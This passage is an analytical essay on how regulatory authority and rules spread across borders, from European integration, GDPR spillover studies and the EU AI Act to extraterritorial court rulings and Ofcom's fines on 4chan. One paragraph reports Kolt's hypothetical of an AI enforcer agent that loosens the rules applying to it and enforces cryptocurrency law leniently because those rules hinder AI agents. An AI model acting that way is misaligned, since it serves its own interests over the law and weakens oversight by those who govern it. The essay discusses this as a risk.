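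The political scientist Ernst Haas described a gentler form of growth in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Haas argued that they would find it hard to run those industries well without also coordinating related matters, such as transport, and that officials and interest groups would then press for the authority to expand. Political scientists call this functional spillover, although here the authority itself spreads. In 1957 the same six countries agreed to create a common market and a joint authority for atomic energy, which seemed to support Haas's argument.

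Information systems can grow in much the same way, a process known as function creep. In 2020 Singapore's government assured people that data from its TraceTogether app would be used only to trace coronavirus infections. The following January, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law that restricted police use to serious crimes but did not end it. By then most of the population had joined the scheme.

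In Europe, though, expansion needed political consent, and countries sometimes refused it. France's National Assembly rejected a treaty for a European army in 1954. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle kept French ministers away from the Community's council for months, partly to prevent a move to majority voting. Haas later revised the theory to allow for leaders like de Gaulle. Foreign courts can also refuse to help an enforcer extend its reach, as American courts may do with Ofcom's judgments. Functional spillover is best understood as a pressure that governments can resist, though resisting has drawbacks.

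The major powers would keep this power of refusal if they could amend a night watchman's duties only by consensus. But authority can grow without an amendment. In 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice ruled that Community law gave individuals rights they could enforce in national courts, and that it overrode conflicting national laws. The treaties did not expressly say either. A panel that interpreted the watchman's duties could enlarge them in the same way.

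A duty defined by its purpose creates a larger problem. If the watchman must stop anything that could threaten its ability to keep the peace, its reach will grow whenever somebody invents a technology that might be used against it. It will not need permission, because the founders consented to all such expansions before anyone knew what they would be. European governments could boycott meetings or, like Britain, leave altogether, but a country could not leave the jurisdiction of a watchman that nobody is strong enough to resist. The reply from European history therefore works much better for a remit that lists particular acts than for one that includes self-protection.

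The people who control an enforcer could also apply its existing rules selectively. Kolt warns that companies might direct their AI agents to enforce or ignore certain laws to suit their business interests, and that governments might use agents to suppress dissent. Officials may eventually let agents decide which laws to enforce and against whom. If an agent also had some influence over the rules that applied to it, it could relax them. Kolt gives the example of an agent that enforces cryptocurrency regulations leniently because they make it harder for AI agents to do business online. An enforcer's remit can therefore shrink where that suits it or its owners, even while it grows elsewhere.

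### When nobody can break the rule

An enforcer that catches or prevents every breach might also affect how laws change. Legislatures, courts and voters decide whether to keep a rule, which is outside the enforcer's remit, but people sometimes influence that decision by breaking the rule. Kolt fears that perfect enforcement would end civil disobedience against unjust laws, and that AI agents could police online conversation ruthlessly. Perfect enforcement might also slow legal reform, because the authorities could punish people who wanted to challenge a law before they could make their case.

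*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt wrote with Nicholas Caputo and other colleagues, adds that most laws were made by people who expected only partial enforcement. A legislature that knows the police will miss most minor offences can write a broad rule and rely on them to overlook the harmless cases. An AI that enforced the same rule without exception would in effect enforce a stricter law than anyone had chosen. The paper describes people's ability to resist the law as a useful feature. But it also warns that AI systems with the same freedom to choose which laws to follow could undermine the principle that the law applies equally to everyone.

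Wang and colleagues recount that legal scholars were already debating perfect enforcement in the 2000s. One article asked whether it would be right to fit cars with a device that stops them from starting if it detects too much alcohol on the driver's breath. Sceptics pointed to civil disobedience, to how much of ordinary social and economic life depends on minor rule-breaking, and to emergencies that call for human judgement. For instance, somebody who has had a few drinks may need to drive away from a wildfire.

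The argument about reform is more convincing for prevention than for punishment. If a car will not start, nobody commits an offence, so no defendant can ask a court to strike down the law. An enforcer that punished every offence after the fact would produce plenty of defendants. It would also make influential people feel the effects of laws they now break with impunity. President Ulysses Grant said in his first inaugural address, in 1869, that strict enforcement was the most effective way he knew to get a bad law repealed. Perfect punishment could therefore speed up some reforms, at least in a democracy, though the people punished first would suffer for it. The night watchman and the nightwatchmen in space would both work mainly by prevention.

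Perfect enforcement could also do a lot of good. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether AI should reflect people's aspirations or their flaws, points out that most lawbreakers are not protesting against injustice. They commit fraud, theft, bribery and intimidation to benefit themselves, and they harm others. The paper discusses whether AI systems should help such people and does not assess perfect enforcement. But it does support applying rules predictably and impersonally, and an enforcer that caught everyone would at least leave officials no room to single out their enemies. However, an enforcer cannot easily spare the few people whose disobedience is valuable without judging which laws are unjust.

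These arguments assume that a capable enforcer will enforce rules to the letter. Major League Baseball spent seven years trying to automate one of the clearest rules in sport, then decided against it. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. The strike zone is a box above home plate whose top and bottom depend on the batter's body. In 2019 the league began testing a tracking system that could make these calls. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven league officials and eleven fans, watched games that used the system and attended umpire training camps.

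At first the league had the system enforce the three-dimensional strike zone in the rulebook. Players complained, especially about curveballs, which drop so steeply that they can clip a small part of the zone. The written rule makes these pitches strikes, but umpires usually call them balls. Umpires warned that nobody would believe the system if it called them strikes. The league replaced the three-dimensional zone with a flat one, and later moved it from the front of the plate to the middle so that the results would match what players were used to.

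The rulebook bases the zone on how the batter stands, but the cameras could not measure this reliably enough, so the automated zone instead runs from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. The league chose those percentages partly to make games more entertaining. It had hoped that a smaller zone would get more balls into play, but walks increased to offset the fall in strikeouts. The final setting reduced strikeouts slightly.

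The league also limited how often the system could be used. Umpires still call every pitch, and a team may appeal to the system until it has lost two challenges in a game. In trials in the top minor league in 2024, teams made an average of 3.9 challenges per game, on about 1 per cent of pitches. That year the league surveyed players and coaches, and 54 per cent preferred challenges, 38 per cent wanted umpires to make all the calls and 8 per cent wanted full automation. Among fans, 47 per cent preferred challenges, 30 per cent wanted umpires to make all the calls and 23 per cent wanted full automation. The league adopted the challenge system for every major league game from the 2026 season.

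One reason to keep the umpires was pitch framing, in which a catcher subtly moves to make a borderline pitch look like a strike. The strike-zone rule does not cover framing, but a machine that called every pitch would have made the skill worthless and damaged the careers of catchers who were good at it. The designers avoided this spillover from perfect enforcement by enforcing the rule less often. Cities do something similar with speed cameras. Wang and colleagues note that many cameras fine only drivers who exceed the limit by several miles an hour, partly to allow for measurement error and partly because the public would not accept stricter enforcement.

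Baseball's experience is good evidence that perfect enforcement is a choice, even when the technology for it is nearly ready, but weaker evidence that governments would choose as carefully. The league writes the rules and runs the enforcer, it could test each version in the minor leagues, and it faced little more than complaints when a version was bad. Wang and colleagues finished their research before the 2026 season, so they could describe what the league intended but not how players adapted. A deliberate gap in enforcement also gives power to whoever sets it. If an agency tells its AI to ignore speeding below a certain margin, drivers will treat the agency's threshold as the speed limit, whatever the legislature wrote.

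Such a gap would make no sense for some of the rules in the night-watchman proposals. Nobody would want an enforcer to miss 1 per cent of engineered pandemics, and hardly anyone thinks people should be free to release one as civil disobedience. The case against perfect enforcement is therefore strongest for an AI that enforces ordinary law, and weak for one that only prevents catastrophes. Property rights, which Forethought includes in its universal code, are closer to ordinary law. Campaigns for land reform have often begun with people occupying land illegally, and a night-watchman that never failed would remove them immediately.

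## The view that spillover depends on conditions, and what the GDPR shows

Two EU laws changed the iPhone, but only the one requiring USB-C charging changed it for people outside Europe. In 2022 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2024 to fit new phones with a USB-C port. Apple put one on the models it launched in September 2023 and sold them worldwide. The other law, the Digital Markets Act, made Apple accept app stores other than its own. From March 2024 Apple let only iPhone users in the EU install them. Users in Japan could do so from late 2025, when a Japanese law required much the same.

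People who think spillover depends on conditions would have expected both results. Making phones with two kinds of port is expensive, but software can easily check which country a user is in. On this view, rules spread where varying treatment by location costs too much, if several other conditions also hold. Most of the evidence concerns how firms respond to EU law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

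### How a strict market sets rules for others

The older name for this kind of spillover is the California effect, which the political scientist David Vogel coined in 1995. In 1970 Congress allowed California to set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the United States. Congress raised the national standards to California's level in 1990, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's next set. The effect is de jure when other governments copy a rule, as they did here, and de facto when firms follow the rule in places that have not adopted it. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the de facto effect with the cancer warnings that California requires on many products. Shoppers in other states see them too, because labelling everything can be cheaper than predicting which boxes will go to California.

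One form can lead to the other. A carmaker that already builds to the strict standard everywhere has a reason to lobby other governments to impose it on its competitors.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's version and set out five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The first is a large market, since firms would otherwise rather leave than comply. The second is regulatory capacity, which is the expertise to write workable rules and the power to detect and punish breaches. The third is a preference for strict standards, because a firm that meets the strictest rule can often sell the same product where the rules are laxer. The fourth is inelastic targets, which cannot escape the rule by moving. A toymaker has to meet EU safety rules to sell to European families wherever its factory is, but an investor can often move money to another country. If targets can move, the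 likely result is displacement instead of norm spillover. The fifth is non-divisibility, which means that behaving differently in different places is impossible or too expensive.

### The arithmetic of splitting a product

Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), turns the last condition into a decision rule. A firm extends a strict standard to other countries if doing so costs less than treating customers there differently. Suppose a firm already complies in the EU. Following the same rule outside the EU would cost another €2 million a year, while running two versions of its product would cost €3 million, so it extends the rule and saves €1 million. If better software cuts the cost of running two versions to €1 million, the firm splits its product, and its customers outside the EU lose the protection even though no law has changed.

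The cost of extending a rule usually grows with the number of customers outside the strict market, but much of the cost of splitting may be fixed. If extending the rule costs €1 per outside customer and splitting costs €3 million, a firm with 2 million such customers extends the rule and a firm with 5 million splits. Cutting the cost of splitting to €1 million moves the break-even point from 3 million customers to 1 million. The cost explanation therefore predicts that small firms will extend rules more often than large ones, and that among firms of similar size, those that do more of their business in the strict market will extend them more often.

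A firm can also leave the EU market. Suppose it earns €5.5 million a year in the EU and must spend €4 million complying there. If extending the rule to its other markets costs another €2 million and splitting its operations costs €3 million, the firm loses money either way and withdraws. If splitting costs only €1 million, it can stay and make €500,000. Cheaper splitting can therefore keep firms within an enforcer's remit, where they obey the rule, while reducing the rule's effect outside it.

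AI may well make splitting cheaper, because systems that write and test code can maintain a second version of a product and keep track of many countries' rules. Geolocation has already made splitting easier online. Frankenreiter points out that websites can now use it to tell where their visitors are, which the sceptics Goldsmith answered in the 1990s had thought impossible.

Firms sometimes have to sell separate versions of a product to stay in two markets. If one country requires them to delete a record that another requires them to keep, no single version can be legal in both. The strictest standard can spread only to countries where complying with it is legal.

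The decision rule covers only what firms do with their products, and an enforcer can affect outsiders in other ways. A night watchman's ban on war would change the terms of trade between strong and weak countries even if firms could cheaply tailor their products to each country. Bradford's theory is also about enforcers that control access to a market. Josephson quotes Bradford's observation that the EU has had little success in exporting its human rights norms to North Africa and the Middle East, because it cannot easily police the treatment of people who never enter its market. An AI that could physically prevent violations would not need to control market access, so a small market or an easily divided product would not limit its reach.

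### What websites did when the GDPR took effect

The GDPR restricts what organisations may do with personal data and gives people rights over it, such as the right to have it erased. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law applies to websites based in the EU and to foreign ones that target or monitor people there, but not to a website outside the EU whose users are also outside. In 2018 Google and Facebook nevertheless announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, which many commentators took as proof of the Brussels effect.

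Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, looked for the effect in websites' connections to other companies' servers. When a page loads, it usually contacts these servers to fetch advertisements, measure traffic or display videos. The companies can use the contact to collect personal data, and some place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the device later. Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted how many outside domains each one contacted. They sorted the sites by where their owners were based and whether they had an EU audience, which they inferred from web addresses, languages and traffic. They estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect, allowing for differences between sites and for each group's existing trend.

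| Where the site is based | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites beyond the GDPR's reach reduced the number of outside domains they contacted by 2.2 per cent, about three tenths of the reduction at sites entirely within the EU. They contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so the fall is roughly equivalent to one site in three dropping one supplier.

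The change was also short-lived. By November 2018, the sites the law did not cover were contacting far more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their cookie use had returned to its earlier level by October, while the sites the law covered kept theirs down. Cookie use then fell in all four groups, at about the time Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies.

Peukert and colleagues had no clean control group, because the GDPR could have influenced any website in the world. They checked one rival explanation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal broke, so the scandal probably does not explain the whole change.

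Even if the GDPR caused the fall, the cost of splitting may not be the reason. In 2018 nobody knew exactly when a foreign website counted as targeting Europeans, and firms faced large fines if they guessed wrong, so some may have cut back to be safe. Sites outside the thousand most popular did nearly all the cutting. This fits both explanations, since a small firm may struggle both to run two versions of its site and to pay for legal advice.

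The GDPR also had an effect that the decision rule does not cover. Peukert and colleagues found that, worldwide, the number of websites using Google's services fell by about 2.6 per cent, but its competitors lost more, so Google's market share rose by about 0.27 percentage points from just under 30 per cent. A privacy law had slightly strengthened the industry's largest firm in places where the law did not apply, though no one there had adopted a rule about competition.

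### What firms promised their users

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) compared the privacy policies on firms' American and European websites and found that 75 per cent of the firms used the same policy for both. The sample was 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. Marotta-Wurgler said that firms were more likely to extend protections that were cheap to provide, which supports the cost explanation. Davis cautioned that many American policies and some European ones still fell short of the GDPR.

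The strongest predictor of spillover was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that compliance staff in Europe may pass on resources and norms to their American colleagues, or convince them that the GDPR is important. If so, a rule can spread through a company's compliance staff as well as through its products.

There could also be a legal reason. The GDPR covers data processing connected with a firm's EU office even if the customer is elsewhere, and it was unclear how far this went. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the idea that firms feared punishment if their American policy applied to EU residents. But that is different from fearing that an office in Dublin might bring American customers under the law.

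Frankenreiter found much less spillover, and titled an earlier version of the article *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*. Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Between April and July 2018, the American policies grew by an average of 16.7 per cent and the European ones by 59.6 per cent. These groups contained different kinds of websites, so Frankenreiter also looked at 67 services with separate American and European versions. About half had added noticeably more text to the European policy.

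Longer policies do not necessarily give people more rights, so coders checked a random sample of policies for nine things that the GDPR requires. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 American websites in the sample met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10, or 6.7 per cent, did so for Americans. Most firms that wrote these protections for Europeans therefore withheld them from Americans.

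The two results differ less than they seem to. In Frankenreiter's sample, 58 websites gave Europeans better written protection than Americans. The other 92, or 61 per cent, treated both groups alike, which is not far from the 75 per cent of firms with a single policy. But using one policy for everybody is evidence of spillover only if the policy contains the foreign rule, and at least 82 of those 92 websites met no more than half of the requirements for either group.

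A single policy can also give people different rights. Pinterest's American policy listed options such as seeing, correcting or deleting one's data, but introduced them with "If you're an EEA user, you can", which limited them to users in the European Economic Area. A researcher who only compared the texts shown to Americans and Europeans would have found no difference.

The samples differ too. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms with websites for both American and European customers, whereas Frankenreiter started with the most visited websites in the United States, some of which may have had little reason to think about the GDPR. This explains part of the gap, but not why the firms that did comply treated Americans and Europeans differently.

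### Whether cost explains the pattern

Divisibility helps explain why these results differ from the changes in tracking. A firm can restrict the right to erasure to Europeans by adding a few words to its policy and checking where each request comes from. But removing an advertising company's code from a website may mean changing the site for everyone, and Frankenreiter accepts that a study of privacy policies would miss such changes. Even so, tracking is partly divisible. Frankenreiter cites a study by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, who found that many sites used cookies differently for visitors inside and outside the EU.

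The cost explanation is worse at predicting which firms extend the rules. Frankenreiter examined 70 American websites that had strengthened their policies, and asked which had given Americans and Europeans the same rights. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. Larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, the opposite of what the cost explanation predicts. In Frankenreiter's model, an online shop with about 22 million visits a month has a 23.5 per cent chance of giving both groups the same rights, and one with about 113 million has a 40.2 per cent chance.

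Customers' wishes may explain some of this. In the model, a dating or adult website the size of the smaller shop has an 80.6 per cent chance, presumably because people will not use one unless they trust it with their secrets. Large firms such as Google and Facebook may also have wanted to persuade American politicians that the country did not need its own privacy law. The sample has only 70 websites, so these explanations are little more than informed guesses. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis support the cost explanation with evidence about which protections firms extend. Frankenreiter's evidence against it is about which firms extend them, so both could be right. For example, a large firm might offer everyone the cheap protections to help its reputation and keep the expensive ones for Europeans.

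How long the spillover lasts depends on why a firm follows the foreign rule. If splitting its operations would be very expensive, the firm will keep following the rule even if its customers and managers dislike it. A firm that follows the rule for its reputation can easily stop. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let anyone ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019 the company promised complete deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

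### Features that firms change or withhold only in the EU

Some firms treated European and American users differently from the start. Amazon showed Americans, Britons and Germans essentially the same privacy policy until 22 May 2018, when it rewrote the policy on its European websites and left the American one unchanged. The new version suggested that Amazon had stopped tracking whether Europeans opened its emails. WhatsApp published a long account of GDPR rights on its German website that spring, but did not change its American policy until 2020.

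Even Facebook, a standard example of the Brussels effect, made exceptions. It told users that it would use facial recognition only if they had turned it on. EU users had to turn it on themselves, but Facebook had already turned it on for many Americans. It had also moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from a contract with its European subsidiary to one with its American company, which put them further from the reach of EU regulators.

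With AI products, firms have often kept a feature out of the EU. In June 2024 Apple said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to European iPhones that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act. It released the features there the following spring. When Meta published its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for the versions that could interpret images excluded people and companies based in the EU. But Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models.

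These cases show that firms can often confine the effects of EU law to the EU. They don't show that running two versions is cheap, because delaying a release may cost much less than building and maintaining a separate compliant version. Firms can also use delays as a bargaining tactic, since European customers who go without a feature may pressure the regulator. And firms probably split their products less often than the public record suggests, because a company has to explain to European customers why it is withholding a feature, but has no reason to announce that it redesigned one worldwide to satisfy EU law.

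### Early forecasts about AI rules

Researchers began to apply Bradford's theory to AI before any major AI laws existed. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, considered the EU's draft AI Act, which would impose the most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. They estimated that these made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They tentatively forecast that parts of the law would spread de facto and de jure. Large American technology companies seemed especially likely to follow some of the high-risk rules outside the EU.

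Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast depended heavily on how early in development a firm would have to split a product into separate versions. They used the term "early forking" for changing a fundamental feature at an early stage, which leaves the firm maintaining two sets of technology in parallel. A firm can switch on a label that says a chatbot is not human in one country and switch it off in another, but a requirement about training data may mean training the model again. They therefore expected spillover for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, which firms sell in many countries. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also doubted that China's rules would spread this way, because many firms already made separate products for the Chinese market.

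Josephson used similar reasoning to estimate the chances that Californian AI laws would have a de facto effect elsewhere. The estimate was about 80 per cent for a law requiring safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal data. Developers could not reliably remove such data from their enormous training sets, and a separate model would be very expensive. The estimate was only about 20 per cent for a law covering models trained with computing power above a set threshold. A developer could save a copy of the model just before it crossed the threshold and sell that version in California, and there seemed to be little public demand for such a law. The estimate for a law resembling the EU's draft was about 80 per cent, partly because the two would reinforce each other.

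In 2025 California passed a law with a computing threshold that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York then agreed to bring its own law on large models closer to California's. This is a de jure effect, which Josephson's 20 per cent estimate did not cover, but it shows that other legislatures can adopt a similar rule even if firms could cheaply limit their compliance to one state. Josephson's estimate also shows how much depends on the details of a rule. Two laws with the same aim, from the same state, could have very different effects outside it, because only one would apply to something that firms can do differently in each state.

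### Copying the form of a law without its purpose

An enforcer can also spread its rules and still be disappointed with the result. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that this could happen with the AI Act. The EU wanted the Act to protect fundamental rights, but it has no general power to pass laws for that purpose, so it relied on its power to regulate the single market and modelled the Act on product safety law.

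Safety regulators usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by its severity. Almada and Radu think this works badly for risks to rights. Some harms are hard to express as numbers, and others build up from many small acts that each look trivial. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so the companies that make AI systems must decide what they mean in practice, often with help from private standards bodies in which the public has little say. A country that copied the Act would have the same problems.

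Almada and Radu worry that this could then limit the EU's own options. Countries in the Council of Europe, which is larger than the EU and includes most of the continent, were negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights that might have made up for the Act's shortcomings. But the EU was pressing for a treaty that resembled the Act. If that approach became the global standard, the EU would find it harder to get anything better later.

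When Discord extended its age checks beyond Britain, it kept the purpose of the British law but used a less strict method. Almada and Radu fear that governments will do the opposite, adopting the EU's methods but achieving little of what the EU wanted. They argue from the texts of laws and from draft negotiating positions, so the harm they describe is a prediction. Some countries that copy the AI Act may also add stronger protections for rights. Still, their argument is a good reason not to measure an enforcer's influence by counting the laws that resemble its own.

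### The AI Act's influence so far

The AI Act covers some foreign companies directly, including those whose systems produce results that people use in the EU. There is still only limited evidence that it has changed what AI companies do beyond this direct coverage. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined privacy documents from 11 developers in five countries, including 74 versions of their main policies, up to August 2025. Most references to EU law were to the GDPR. The clearest trace of the AI Act was a set of additional terms from Mistral, a French company, that explained who was responsible for which duties under the Act.

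Privacy documents are not the best place to look for the AI Act's influence, however. The GDPR requires firms to tell people how they use personal data, while many of the AI Act's duties concern testing, technical documentation and risk management. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also began to apply only in August 2025, the month the data end. Tao and colleagues also noticed that developers sometimes replaced a law's name with a vaguer phrase, which would hide some of that law's influence.

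AI companies vary some of their privacy terms by region. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic's policy has a section for Brazilians, and Meta has separate AI terms for Britain. But the same companies also extend some protections across regions. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 over alleged breaches of the GDPR, OpenAI gave users more control over whether it could train its models on their conversations. Both its European policy and its general one let people opt out. The timing suggests that the Italian regulator had some influence on Americans' ability to opt out, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change.

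The Act could reach further through supply chains than through consumer products, because of the contracts and procurement checks that Okoro and Radeljić describe in their study of four African countries. The pressure on a company depends on the product. A company that sells credit scores to a European lender is much more exposed than a bank that uses a fraud detector only on its own African customers. But if the bank bought the detector from a European vendor, it would still have to understand the vendor's documentation and how the Act classifies the system.

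The Act can therefore influence some of a company's products without influencing others. The effect is less uniform than the phrase "Brussels effect" suggests, at least for companies that can keep their products separate. Okoro and Radeljić point out that smaller firms may not have a list of the AI systems they use, or a contractual right to see the information they would need. Such a firm might find it easier to apply a European customer's demands to everything it does, or to give up the customer, than to keep its products separate.

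In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, though Okoro and Radeljić treat those duties as in force since August of that year. The duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety laws start in August 2028. The Act's bans on certain practices, its rules for general-purpose models and most of its transparency duties already apply.

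Nobody can yet test Siegmann and Anderljung's main forecast, because the delay means the rules they most expected to spread are not in force even in Europe. Some firms will have prepared for the original date and may keep the changes they made, but others now have more time and better tools to work out how to run two versions. The delay also weakens Bradford's condition that the rules be strict. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late and partly because European companies complained about the burden. Governments choose how strict to be, and one that fears its own firms are falling behind foreign competitors may relax a rule before it spreads.

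## Where the law stops at the border and where it does not

Firms decide for themselves how widely to apply a foreign rule, but the law also limits how far the country that made the rule may extend it. Courts have been working out those limits for a century. The limits restrain arrests, seizures and the collection of fines abroad fairly well, but they do much less to restrain a rule's other effects there.

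### From a collision at sea to the effects test

In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that Turkey had no right to try him for what he had done aboard a French ship. The judges split six to six in 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

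The judgment distinguishes enforcing a law from making one. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule or agreement permits it. But a state may apply its laws to people and events abroad unless international law specifically forbids that. Turkey had waited until the officer was on Turkish soil, and the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, so it had broken neither rule. Shipping countries disliked the result, and later treaties reserved such prosecutions for the ship's own country or the officer's, but the broader distinction between making and enforcing laws survived.

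American courts took the permissive half of *Lotus* much further. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (*Alcoa*, 1945), the government sued over a cartel that a Canadian company and several European ones had formed through a Swiss corporation. The members had agreed abroad to limit how much aluminium each produced. Judge Learned Hand held that American antitrust law applied if the members had intended to affect imports into the United States and had affected them. Once the government proved intent, the Canadian company had to prove that there had been no effect.

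Under the effects test, American law could apply to almost any large business agreement, and other governments resented this. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 prohibited British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages, such as the triple damages that American antitrust law allows. It also let British companies that had paid such damages sue in Britain to recover the part that exceeded compensation. The United States could still make rules for British companies and collect from their American assets, but it could not expect help in Britain.

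### The American presumption against extraterritoriality

The US Supreme Court has since narrowed the foreign reach of many American laws by changing how judges read them. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York over allegedly misleading statements about its mortgage business in Florida. The Court ruled that a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. The main securities fraud provision contained no such indication, so it covered only purchases of shares listed on American exchanges and other purchases made in the United States.

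This presumption limits judges, but Congress can override it. Within a month of *Morrison*, Congress passed a law intended to let the government, but not private investors, bring fraud cases over foreign transactions that involved significant conduct in the United States or had a foreseeable substantial effect there.

*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) shows how much a law's reach depends on what counts as "domestic". Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million from former European distributors that sold copies under its brand, mostly outside the United States. All nine justices agreed that the award could not stand, but for different reasons. Five held that trademark law applies only where the defendant uses the mark in commerce in the United States. The other four would have applied it to sales abroad that were likely to confuse American consumers.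 The majority looked at where the defendant acted and the minority at where the harm occurred, which is essentially the old disagreement over *Alcoa*.

Even the majority's stricter test limits only a law's legal force, not its influence. A foreign distributor that sells one product worldwide may drop a disputed brand everywhere to keep its American customers, and no presumption about how to read statutes can prevent that.

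### Orders to remove something everywhere

An internet company can delete a page worldwide as easily as in one country, so a court with power over the company has to decide how much of the world its order should cover.

*Google v CNIL* (2019) concerned Europeans' right to ask a search engine to remove links to outdated or irrelevant pages from searches for their names. France's data protection authority ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European sites and offered to hide them from anyone who appeared to be searching from the requester's country. The authority fined it €100,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law required removal only across the EU, along with measures that at least seriously discouraged people there from finding the links on other versions. It reasoned that many countries do not recognise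 this right, that countries balance privacy against access to information differently, and that EU legislators had given no sign of wanting to set that balance for other countries.

But the Court added that EU law did not forbid worldwide removal, and that national authorities could order it under their own standards for fundamental rights. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020 because French law gave the authority no power to order worldwide removal, though a new French statute could presumably grant it.

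Nine days after the Google ruling, the same Court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "corrupt oaf" and a "lousy traitor". An Austrian court found the post defamatory and ordered Facebook to take it down, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. Austria's Supreme Court asked whether EU law allowed such an order to apply worldwide and to cover later posts with the same or equivalent content. The Court of Justice said it did. The directive on online services set no territorial limit, so an order could apply worldwide if it was consistent with international law.

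The two rulings are compatible because one concerns what EU law requires and the other what it allows. Together they leave a national judge free to restrict what people in Brazil or Japan can read, and leave it to that judge to show restraint.

The Australian judge Geoffrey Kennett showed such restraint in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* in 2024, when he refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide 65 posts from users worldwide. The posts showed a teenager stabbing a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. The country's eSafety Commissioner had first ordered X to remove them, and X hid them from users in Australia. The Commissioner objected that Australians could still see them through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, and obtained the temporary order.

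Kennett agreed with the Commissioner that the statute treats a post as removed only when nobody in Australia can reach it, even through a VPN. But the statute requires a company to take only "all reasonable steps", and Kennett did not think it reasonable for Australia to decide what the whole world could see. Other countries would probably ignore or disparage such an order. There was also unchallenged evidence that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce it, and Kennett thought courts should hesitate to issue orders they cannot enforce. The Commissioner dropped the case the following month.

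The Australian court therefore held back because American judges were likely to refuse enforcement, even though nobody had yet asked them for it. This is probably the most important way that dependence on foreign courts confines a rule, and statistics on unpaid fines do not capture it.

A border limits a court less when the company has a lot to lose in that court's country. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a distributor's websites from its search results worldwide, because the distributor was selling products allegedly based on trade secrets stolen from Equustek, a Canadian manufacturer. Google then persuaded a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. A Canadian judge still refused to lift the order, because the American ruling did not forbid Google to comply with it. Canadian courts could enforce the order by putting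 pressure on Google's Canadian business, without help from the California court.

### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain is in a dispute with 4chan, a company that has nothing in the country to lose. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Online Safety Act covers many American services with no presence in Britain because it has no country-of-origin rule. Ofcom relied on 4chan's roughly 1.4 million monthly users in Britain to show that the company had a sufficient link to the country, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) cites the government's impact assessment, which estimated that the law would apply to 100,000 providers worldwide, only 25,000 of them British.

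In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, and 4chan supplied neither. In October that year Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that eventually reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom added £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography with age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment, and £20,000 because 4chan's terms of service did not explain how it protected users from illegal content. Ofcom threatened further daily penalties of £100 to £500 if 4chan did not fix the breaches by early April, with the two larger daily penalties capped at 60 days. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan* that Ofcom maintained that the Online Safety Act protects people in Britain and does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

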